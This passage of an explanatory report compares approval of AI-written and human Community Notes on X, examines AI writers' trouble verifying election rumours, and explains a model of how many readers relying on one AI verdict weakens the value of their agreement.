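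Outside researchers disagree about whether X displays a larger share of AI notes than of human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and found that X displayed 13.1% of the AI writer's notes and 18.0% of human notes.

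R Street's comparison included notes on every kind of post, whereas AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, where it may be easier to get a note approved. Li and Bakker compared notes only on posts that their AI writer had covered, but the human notes usually came first and so collected more ratings. To remove that advantage, they compared the ratings of people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The ratings were equal in 71% of these comparisons. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%, a small but real advantage for AI.

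Raters preferred the AI notes' sources and neutral tone, but among people who criticised a note, about the same share called it incorrect whether an AI (24%) or a human (23%) had written it. Critics were more likely to say that a note wasn't needed if it was written by AI than by a human, typically because it had corrected a joke or an opinion. The AI writer also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a search for news articles may not reveal how an image was made.

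These ratings measure approval, and X's program optimises for approval at every stage. Approval from people who usually disagree is a reasonable sign of accuracy, but a correct note on a partisan subject may never get it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none received enough support from both political sides. A program that deletes notes with poor early ratings could make this worse by removing accurate notes before they have had time to gain support.

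DiResta's own program also struggled to find evidence. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often post their responses to rumours on social media, which her program couldn't read. It had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. R Street found that AI notes in general rely heavily on outlets such as Reuters and Snopes. The notes can therefore spread existing corrections more widely, but are much less able to provide the first correction of a new rumour.

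In October 2026, NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the midterms that NewsGuard examined on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The AI writers had been adding notes for over a year by then. Coverage of election claims was still low, although it might have been even lower without them.

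### Many readers and one AI

When many people consult the same AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, model readers who judge a news story one after another. Each has a private impression that is right with probability $q$. Each also sees the same AI verdict, which is right with probability $\alpha$, and the judgments of earlier readers. The weight of the AI verdict, measured in private impressions, is

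$$k = \frac{\ln\left(\alpha/(1-\alpha)\right)}{\ln\left(q/(1-q)\right)}$$

Suppose readers are right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. Then $k$ is about 3.4, so a rational first reader follows the AI even when it contradicts her own impression. The second reader therefore learns nothing new from her judgment and follows the AI too. After 100 readers, the story has 100 matching judgments that contain no more information than the AI's verdict, and all of them are wrong 20% of the time. If $k$ is below 1, early readers sometimes act on their own impressions, which can correct a wrong verdict or overturn a right one.

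If 101 such readers had judged the story separately, without AI and without seeing one another's answers, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But readers on social media see one another's answers. In the same model without AI, everyone copies the first reader and is right only 60% of the time. The AI therefore makes this crowd more accurate, but the crowd's agreement is still poor evidence. Counting the 100 judgments as independent is the same mistake the parent made in taking ten personas run by one operator for ten strangers.

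Real people vary in how much they rely on an AI's verdict. Using data from an earlier experiment, Lu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the average participant gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but about as much as three to six other people's judgments. A minority followed the AI straight away. In simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more harm than relying too little on a strong one. The simulated crowd's judgments also stayed more informative when different users saw verdicts from different AI systems.

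The model describes AI verdicts attached to posts. Community Notes differ because people must approve a note before everyone sees it. Still, raters who read a well-sourced AI note before forming their own view may be influenced in the same way. X lets outsiders run their own AI writers, which could add some variety, but X's program produces most of the AI notes.
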